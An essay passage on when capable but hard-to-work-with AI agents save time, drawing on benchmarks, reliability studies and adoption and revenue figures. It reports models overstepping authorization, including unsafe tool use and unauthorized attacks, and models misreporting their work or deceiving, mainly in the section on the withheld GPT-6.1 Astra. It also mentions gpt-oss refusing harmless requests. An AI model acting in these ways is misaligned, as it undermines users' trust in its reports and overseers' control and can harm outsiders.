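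The improvement is large whatever its source. The top APEX score rose from 24.0% in January 2026 to 59.1% after Qwen4 Max came out in November, though the second figure comes from a different version of the test. If a firm had ruled out agents in January because three-quarters of their work failed, that figure would have been out of date by the end of the year.

Under30CEO suggests that firms run their own test with five real tasks, the same messy files that a new employee would get, and their own standard for the results. Five tasks are enough to detect a big difference between agents. An agent that succeeds 12% of the time has about an even chance of failing all five, while one that succeeds 59% of the time has about a 1 in 86 chance. A firm would need several hundred tasks to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one.

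## When a capable but disagreeable system is worth using

Step 3 of the argument in Chiang's novella is that using an ability in practice takes some interaction with people, and step 5 is that the ability therefore goes unused. Neither step accounts for how much interaction is needed or how much work the person gets in return. The coffee firm's manager would put up with ten irritating minutes to save an afternoon, but even a charming system wouldn't be worth an afternoon of her time if it saved her only ten minutes.

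### Trying the model first

Patwardhan and colleagues did a version of this sum for GDPval, the set of professional tasks they built at OpenAI. They imagined an expert who gives a task to a model, reviews the result and does the whole job herself if it isn't good enough. On average this takes

M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model runs, R is the time the review takes, w is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need to do the job alone. Across the 220 published tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for these averages.

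| Model | Win rate against professionals | Speed with no review | Speed with review and rework | Minutes saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | −60 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 6 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 44 |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert and 474 times cheaper when nobody reviewed its work, but only 1.12 times as fast and 1.18 times cheaper when somebody did. Using GPT-4o, the fastest of the four models, would have added an hour to each task. Reviewing the work takes 27% as long as doing the job, so a model whose work is good enough less than 27% of the time wastes time even if it answers instantly.

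Patwardhan and colleagues used the rate at which graders preferred the model's work to a professional's as w, which is a high bar. Other experts later rated GPT-5's losing submissions and found about 29% of them unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If a firm accepts anything usable, w rises from 39% to about 82%, and the saving rises from 44 minutes to more than three and a half hours. In this calculation, the firm's standards affect the saving more than its choice among the four models.

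The sum also overstates the models' usefulness because it leaves out the time needed to write briefs, which the benchmark supplied. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to look in the files, GPT-5 did worse. A user who leaves out such details therefore gets a lower w. Models also won less often on longer tasks, so they are least likely to save time on the jobs where the most time could be saved.

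### Three agents with the same ability

Two more costs need to go into the formula before it can describe a disagreeable agent. One is B, the time a person spends briefing and steering it. The other comes from mistakes that get past the review, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out. If e is the chance of such a mistake and L is the time it eventually costs, the expected loss is eL. M can go, because the person can do something else while the agent runs. The time a job takes with the agent is then

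B + R + (1 − w)H + eL

and subtracting this from H gives

time saved = wH − B − R − eL

The agent saves the person wH minutes on average, minus the time she spends dealing with it, B + R, and the time lost to undetected errors. If three agents each produce acceptable work half the time on a job that would take a person 400 minutes, each saves 200 minutes before those subtractions. We assume for now that no mistakes get past the review.

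| Agent | Briefing (B) | Review (R) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to work with | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Hard to work with | 80 | 160 | −40 |
| Checked by machine | 20 | 5 | 175 |

The first two agents would get the same score on a test of finished work, but the easy one saves over an hour and the hard one wastes 40 minutes. The hard agent would need an acceptance rate of 60% to break even, compared with 30% for the easy one. Step 5 is therefore correct for the hard agent, because its ability is real but a sensible person would leave it unused. Curtness would matter little in the machine-checked agent, because a person spends only 25 minutes on it.

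The formula doesn't include how pleasant the agent is, but dislike can still matter if a minute with the agent feels worse than a minute of ordinary work. Suppose it feels k times as bad. The easy agent is then worth using as long as 120k is less than 200, so k must be below about 1.7. With the machine-checked agent, k could be as high as 8. Unpleasantness could easily stop someone from using an agent that takes two hours of her time, but it would have to be extreme to stop her from using one that takes 25 minutes.

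The formula underestimates the agents in one respect, since it assumes that the person throws away rejected work and starts again. If repairs always took a third as long as starting again, as METR's researchers guessed for the four code changes they examined, even the hard agent would save 93 minutes. But a person has to understand work before repairing it, so work that is hard to follow would probably take longer to repair.

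Undetected errors can just as easily wipe out the time saved. If the easy agent makes one in every twenty jobs, and each takes 1,000 minutes to fix, the expected loss is 50 minutes per job and the saving falls from 80 minutes to 30. Cutting the review from 100 minutes to 50 would save another 50 minutes, but the manager would be worse off if it let through more than one extra error in every twenty jobs. Strictly, e should count only the errors the agent makes beyond those the person would have made herself, since an exhausted bookkeeper also sends reminders to customers who have paid.

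### Eight good jobs in a row

An average success rate can give the wrong impression of a worker who does the same job every week. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will get eight in a row right only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Its chance of sending all forty of the coffee firm's reminders correctly is 1.5%. With a 99% success rate per reminder, that chance is 67%, and with 99.9% it is 96%.

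An agent that averages 90% might always get nine kinds of invoice right and always get the tenth wrong. The manager could then handle the tenth kind herself and stop checking the rest. If the failures were random, she would have to check every invoice, even though the average is the same.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure this difference. They ran agents several times on each task and scored their consistency as

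(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA sets general research tasks that require web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose steadily across the release period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

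Several of the weaknesses they found would add to the costs in the formula. On GAIA, some models did markedly worse when the same request was worded differently, so their users might spend extra time rewording requests. Recent models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong. If an agent reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its estimate is accurate overall but doesn't help a manager decide which answers to check. On τ-bench, the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund, which can be expensive if the mistake gets past the review.

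A model's consistency score can fall as the model improves, though. A weak model that always fails a task scores 1, and if its successor succeeds half the time, the score drops to 0 even though the successor is more useful. Some of the slow progress in consistency may therefore come from models that used to fail every time and now sometimes succeed. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness per benchmark, and their τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for later ones.

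In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers doubt it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Very accurate agents might also make the question of reliability unimportant. The researchers think that would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy where an agent works alone and the stakes are high. A coffee firm could probably manage with less.

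They also argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. When the agent is an assistant, somebody catches its mistakes, and the time that takes is R. The firm can therefore have a manager check the agent's work, or let the agent work unsupervised and accept the errors. If the agent is also unpleasant, the manager will be tempted to leave it unsupervised.

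### Work that a program can check

The machine-checked agent in the table saves 175 minutes because a program does nearly all the reviewing. It would break even with an acceptance rate of just over 6%. It saves more if it can try again, because the program can reject failures without using anyone's time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 97%, and the saving would rise to about six hours.

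Trying again is much less attractive when a person has to read every attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task would take if their expert kept asking for new versions until one was good enough. With GPT-5, the expert would finish 1.39 times as fast as when working alone, but with GPT-4o the task would take more than twice as long. They suggest that these estimates are too pessimistic, because a real user would improve the request each time and get quicker at reviewing. But attempts at the same task tend to fail together. If GPT-5.2's attempts at the APEX tasks had been independent, it would have passed about 88% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, instead of 40%.

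Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a piece of code. A scoring program runs each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Thousands of versions fail, but no one has to discuss them with the models. A person still has to write the scoring program, and the search will find any loophole in it. For example, a school that scored timetables only by how well they used its rooms might get one that gives a teacher five minutes to cross town.

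Mathematics has the strictest automatic check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer verifies every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which presented attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company had addressed this difficulty by August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an early Astra model's solutions to ten further problems, with a Lean version of each proof also written by the model. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the ten had any unproved steps. Finding the solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000 in computing.

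On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger collection from an unnamed model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, which came from about 4,000 problems. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Briefing the model therefore took very little time per problem, so how pleasant it was to deal with hardly mattered.

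Review time varied a great deal. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. It plans to add more Lean proofs, but until then human readers have to check the remaining results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that experts typically need months or years to review a major result.

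Lean can't replace all of that reading. It confirms that a proof follows from its assumptions, but somebody has to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem and that the result is new and worth having. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work and fit it into what they know. People edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI plans better explanations and citations. A valid proof is still valid if it is badly written, but other mathematicians may take longer to build on it.

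Most offices have no automatic checker like Lean. A program could check that the coffee firm's agent sent forty reminders and that none went to the hotel, but it couldn't check whether a reminder would offend a loyal customer. Many firms would struggle to write down what the program should check. About a quarter of the AI companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed had no explicit criteria for judging their product's work. A firm with a vague goal can't hand the checking to a program until it decides what it wants.

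### Someone in between

The person who wants the work can have someone else deal with the agent. Suppose the firm hires a specialist who knows the difficult agent's habits and can brief it in 20 minutes and review its work in 100. The manager spends 15 minutes explaining the job to the specialist. The total is 135 minutes instead of 240, so a loss of 40 minutes becomes a saving of 65.

That assumes the specialist's time costs the same as the manager's. If the specialist's time costs about one and a half times as much, the arrangement breaks even, and at twice as much it loses the equivalent of 55 minutes. A specialist is therefore most useful where the agent is very hard to handle or where several people can share the specialist's knowledge. People played a similar role in OpenAI's August results, working with the model to turn its raw arguments into manuscripts.

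A second model would be much cheaper. A firm could use it to clarify what the manager means by "late" before passing on the request, to turn a table of contract codes into a list of people to phone, or to do a first review. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare pieces of work the way their experts did. Its judgments matched the experts' 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts' matched each other's. A firm could reasonably use such a model to weed out the worst drafts. But because the experts themselves often disagreed, the manager would be unwise to send the remaining drafts to customers unread.

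An intermediary can also make a bad worker harder to spot. If the agent has sent 31 reminders but reports 40, a second model that only makes the report more polite will repeat the error. To catch it, the second model would need access to the outbox and a reason to check it. A clearer and friendlier report may also increase e, because the manager will have less reason to suspect it. And some problems don't come from the agent's manner, as VirlFriday found when it disguised Andro's new owners as Talbot. If the manager doesn't know what she wants, a specialist or a second model will have to keep asking her, which will use up much of the time they were meant to save.

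### Training once and copying many times

A company can also spend the time improving the agent itself, as VirlFriday did with Andro. If the training costs F and the company makes N copies, each copy has to bear

F/N + the cost of using it

Spread over 100,000 users, the $202,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero's reward training would be about $2 each.

The same calculation works for time. Suppose that 1,000 hours of patient training would make the hard agent as easy to work with as the easy one, saving someone two hours on every job. Those savings would equal the training time after 500 jobs. A firm with one such job a week would need almost ten years to recover the time. A supplier whose customers do 500 a day would need one day, even if its trainers disliked the work. Step 4 of the argument, that people avoid something charmless, is therefore a much weaker objection to a mass-market product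 than to one that a single firm trains for itself.

The improvement doesn't always require retraining. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general instruction telling GPT-5 to check its work, turn each page into an image and look for layout faults. The instruction eliminated the stray black squares that had spoiled over half of the model's PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points. On a 404-minute task, that gain is worth about 20 minutes, and anyone can copy the instruction for free.

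Copying can't help with what differs between customers. No supplier can train an agent to know about the hotel's arrangement, so each firm has to pay that part of B itself. Copies also share their faults, so a mistaken idea about refunds could cost every customer money in the same week. A new version of the underlying model may undo some of the training without anybody noticing. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, 70% of the companies relied on developers who did the testing as a side task.

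### When the job changes halfway

All these ways of reducing interaction work best when someone can specify the job in advance. Xu and colleagues describe work that stays open after delivery because other people still have to approve it or add to it, or because a later event reopens it. A designer's client may not know what she dislikes until she sees the first draft. Someone then has to give the agent a new brief and review the work again, and a program written to check the old requirements may approve work she dislikes.

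Suppose the client changes her mind once, and a person doing the job alone would need an extra hour. H rises to 460 minutes, so an agent whose work is acceptable half the time saves 230 minutes, minus the time spent on briefing and review. If the change means repeating all the briefing and review, the easy agent's saving of 80 minutes becomes a loss of 10, and the hard agent's loss grows from 40 minutes to 250. An agent that accepts a two-line correction and marks what it has changed might need only another 5 minutes of briefing and 20 of review. It would still save 85 minutes, even if it were never friendly.

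## What adoption does and does not show about usefulness

The number of people using an agent doesn't reliably show whether it is useful, because few offices compare the time an agent saves with the time it takes up. The coffee firm could turn down an agent that would save its manager an afternoon a week, or keep paying for one that takes up more of her time than it saves.

Arguments from adoption often fail to distinguish three claims: that a system scores well, that people don't use it, and that it wouldn't help them. Step 5 of the argument in Chiang's novella is only the second claim, that the ability goes unused. If a top-scoring model has few users, concluding that its scores meant nothing also requires evidence about the work it would have done.

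### Why people leave useful systems alone

The simplest reason a firm might turn down a capable agent is its price. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison is OpenAI's own, and Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks. But if the comparison is roughly right, a firm could agree that Fable does excellent work and still refuse to pay for it.

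Firms may also decide against using an agent for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its work. A manager may have a spreadsheet that she has used for ten years. A law firm may have promised its clients that no supplier will keep their documents. An accountant who signs a set of accounts is responsible for them, whoever prepared them. A firm that can send forty reminders in five minutes gains little until someone is free to take the phone calls that follow.

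People also use unhelpful systems because an employer tells them to, because the system is free, or because they wrongly believe it saves them time, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

Distrust has attracted the most research. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well students would do on a business course. Participants could tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the model's. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

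This gives only limited support to step 4, that people avoid something charmless, because the participants were reacting to errors by a formula that produced only a number. The aversion is also not universal. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective.

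Avoiding an agent after one bad mistake may also be good judgement if the agent fails unpredictably, especially if each failure takes days to fix. Dropping a forecasting formula after a single miss is usually unwise, because the formula's average error is known.

### Two high scorers with a poor reputation

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with some of the best test scores of the time. It got about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which was about twice the score of the best earlier commercial model. xAI said a more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, answered every question on the 2025 AIME maths contest correctly. Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 was better than PhD level in every subject but might sometimes lack common sense.

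Reviewers found Grok slow and less impressive in everyday work than on tests. The blogger Simon Willison showed that when he asked for its opinion on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it searched for Musk's posts before answering. An earlier version had posted antisemitic messages on X days before the launch. An office could easily have decided against Grok without trying it on any work.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, publishes how much text it routes to each model. Grok 4 handled far less of this traffic than Grok Code Fast 1, a smaller and less capable xAI model that reached the top of OpenRouter's ranking within weeks of its release in August 2025. Both models had the Grok brand, so its reputation can't have been enough to keep developers away. But the smaller model was also faster and much cheaper, several coding tools offered it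 free for a time, and it was built for use inside such tools. OpenRouter's counts don't show how much each of these differences contributed to its greater use, and they exclude people who used Grok through X or bought it directly from xAI.

A later xAI model did well when people couldn't see its name. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks xAI second among developers on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, with 1,495 points to Anthropic's 1,503. That eight-point gap means people would prefer the Anthropic model's answers about 51% of the time, so this preference would explain little of a large difference in use between the two. Stanford HAI expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more to users as scores converge.

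OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025 for anyone to download and run on their own machines, are a weaker example of a high scorer that nobody used. With access to tools, the larger model scored 97.9% on the 2025 AIME math exam and the smaller one 98.7%. Users complained that the models refused harmless requests and knew too few facts. On OpenAI's own test of questions about people, the larger model gave false answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar reasoning scores. These complaints are partly about missing ability, which a friendlier manner wouldn't supply. The models also needed an unfamiliar message format, and some hosting companies ran them badly at first, so some users were judging a faulty installation.

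People used the gpt-oss models more than complaints on social media suggested. In OpenRouter's study of the year to November 2025, OpenAI ranked fifth among makers of open models by volume of text, although gpt-oss had been available for less than four months of that year. The ranking also leaves out people who ran the models privately, which is one of the main reasons to choose an open model.

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, compared benchmark scores with adoption across 50 agents. They measured adoption using public data such as software downloads and GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. The rank correlation between scores and adoption was only 0.05, and they concluded that an agent's ability to complete tasks doesn't predict how widely people adopt it.

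Their data can't support that conclusion. OpenAI's Codex had the second-highest score of the 11 agents tested on SWE-bench Verified, but its adoption score was zero because it had no public repository, package or extension to count. Every agent without published test results got a neutral benchmark score of 0.5. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that closed products are a blind spot. Among the 35 agents with public repositories, a combination of test scores and favourable comments correlated at 0.52 with GitHub stars, but they don't report how much of that came from the test scores.

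The correlation between adoption and favourable comments was −0.29, perhaps because popular tools attract more criticism. If so, a long list of complaints could be a sign that many people use a system. But the correlation was slightly positive before 14 agents were added, so it may change again.

### More firms use AI, but profits are slower to show it

Surveys show that most US firms still don't use AI, but a growing minority do. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*, discussed figures from the US Census Bureau's regular survey. The share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change in the wording of the question. This figure gives every firm equal weight, so a café with three employees counts as much as a bank. It also doesn't distinguish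 a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot from one that runs its accounts with agents.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also published in August, found faster growth among large companies. Among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

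The new agents may have achieved nothing, but we can't tell from a yes-or-no question about profit, because a company whose gain had grown from small to large would answer yes both times. Companies also spend money on training, software and reorganisation before they save any. However, managers who have just approved a large project have a reason to report a benefit, and McKinsey sells advice on such projects. The survey is good evidence that large firms are adopting agents, but we can infer little from it about how much the agents help.

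### What customers pay

Revenue is harder to inflate than a survey answer. Anthropic has published detailed accounts because it went public in November 2026, while most of OpenAI's figures come from leaks.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in a share filing, which have to be audited |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |
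| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Interim figure, normally unaudited |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | Unaudited, from an unnamed person |
| OpenAI, yearly rate in September 2026 | About $50 billion | Unaudited, told to investors |

The first two Anthropic figures appear in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the third in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company earned 3.7 times as much in those three months as in all of 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) says OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year.

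The two companies' revenue figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to a Russian report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method records $100 and the second records $80. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), so the difference could be large.

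Reports also differ on OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over twelve months. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, says the figure was later revised down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting.

The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue much better. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that the yearly rate grew by 70% during the quarter. If the rate ended at $50 billion, it began at about $29 billion, and steady growth would give about $10 billion in revenue for the quarter. If it ended at $70 billion, the quarter's revenue would have been about $14 billion. Growth then seems to have stopped for a while, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized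 Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the rate was unchanged two months later.

Even the lowest of these figures contradicts the idea that high-scoring AI generally goes unadopted. Many of the buyers are businesses that buy repeatedly. More than 11,900 customers brought Anthropic at least $100,000 each over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

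Revenue doesn't show whether the models are worth the money. Anthropic's customers mostly pay according to how much they use a model, so an agent that fails three times before it succeeds may bring in four times as much as one that succeeds on the first try. The revenue also includes money from customers that Anthropic later found were breaking its rules. Nolan reports the company's estimate that these customers accounted for 5% to 7% of the year's revenue.

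OpenAI's prices may also be too low to last. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports, whereas Anthropic lost $567 million on more revenue. Some of OpenAI's customers might leave if they had to cover the full cost. Revenue can also understate use, since only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it.

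Anthropic's latest quarter is the closest these accounts come to showing that dislike reduced sales. Revenue grew by 47%, after growing by more than 140% in the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi gives several possible reasons for the slowdown. One is that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, although Opus 5 had taken the top places on AA-Briefcase, the test built from thousands of messy office files. The post also mentions the strength of OpenAI's Astra, a problem with data retention on Anthropic's Fable models, and a possible seasonal dip. Dislike may have slowed Anthropic's growth, but revenue still rose quickly.

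### More code, and what becomes of it

The amount people produce with AI is a slightly better measure of usefulness than the number of people who use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) describes a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The order had little immediate effect, and pull requests per developer approached double their old level only after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice.

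Much of the extra work fell to reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. If half the reviewers have stopped reading closely, a doubling in approved changes could mean more good work or just easier approval.

Open-source projects show some of the same signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code. Among "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the strongest signs of automation, the share of changes formally reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Ordinary AI-assisted changes also got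 less review than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may have caused it.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase.

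So most of the extra activity had not reached users by the time of the study. Some of it may be waiting for review or a decision about release. Developers may also be making software that few people want, now that it is so easy to try. Download counts also depend on how many new programs people have time to install, and they exclude software that a firm writes only for itself. If the coffee firm's manager has an agent build her a tool for tracking late payments, the tool could save her hours without anyone downloading it. The study is still a strong reason not to treat a 180% increase in coding as a 180% increase in useful work.

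### A model that its maker withheld

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before its planned October release, so customers never had a chance to avoid it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, says people had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users about its work.

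These faults are like those of the agent that writes to the hotel against instructions, or sends 31 reminders and reports sending 40. Jain said the new model was less inclined to give up when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. A more persistent agent may finish more of its jobs and still be a worse worker if its user can't trust its reports. OpenAI also had to consider outsiders whose systems an agent might break into, because customers' estimates of time saved don't include harm to other people.

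A model can pass one test of whether it stays within its authorization and do badly on another. OpenAI built such a test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, in its own simulations, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks.

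OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for customers' hardest projects, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model's documents and spreadsheets follow directions more closely. But the problem with reports remained. OpenAI's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A buyer would want to know this before letting the model chase payments, however well it scores on professional tasks.

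### When tests understate usefulness

Tests can also make a model look less useful than it could become, because they usually measure how well it does a job designed for people. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, describes how factories adopted electricity. Many owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor, changed nothing else and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after factories had put a separate motor on each machine and could arrange the machines to suit the work. A careful test in 1900 would have shown that an electric motor was a reasonable substitute for a steam engine, but it would have missed these later gains.

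On this view, firms are still at the stage of the single large motor. The coffee firm has its agent write reminders because a person used to write them. It might do better to have the agent notice in the first week that a customer's orders are shrinking, which nobody ever had time to check. No test of reminder-writing would measure the value of that. The gap that puzzles Sutskever, between models' test results and their economic impact, might then exist partly because firms have not yet reorganised.

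He and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for a delay of this kind, because the gain they measured came with months of practice. The tools also improved during those months, but output still reached 1.5 times its old level when the researchers strictly controlled for the calendar month. A trial lasting an afternoon would have missed most of that gain. The study counts pull requests, so it shows that developers learned to produce more changes but doesn't measure how much those changes were worth.

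Any disappointing result can be excused as a delay, which weakens this argument. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors, but plenty of other inventions were never worth reorganising around, and in the early years the two kinds would have looked much alike. The argument can still be tested. If firms mainly need time, the companies in McKinsey's survey that began scaling agents in 2026 should report more profit from them by 2028, even if they keep the same models. If most of them still report none, lack of practice will be a much less convincing explanation.
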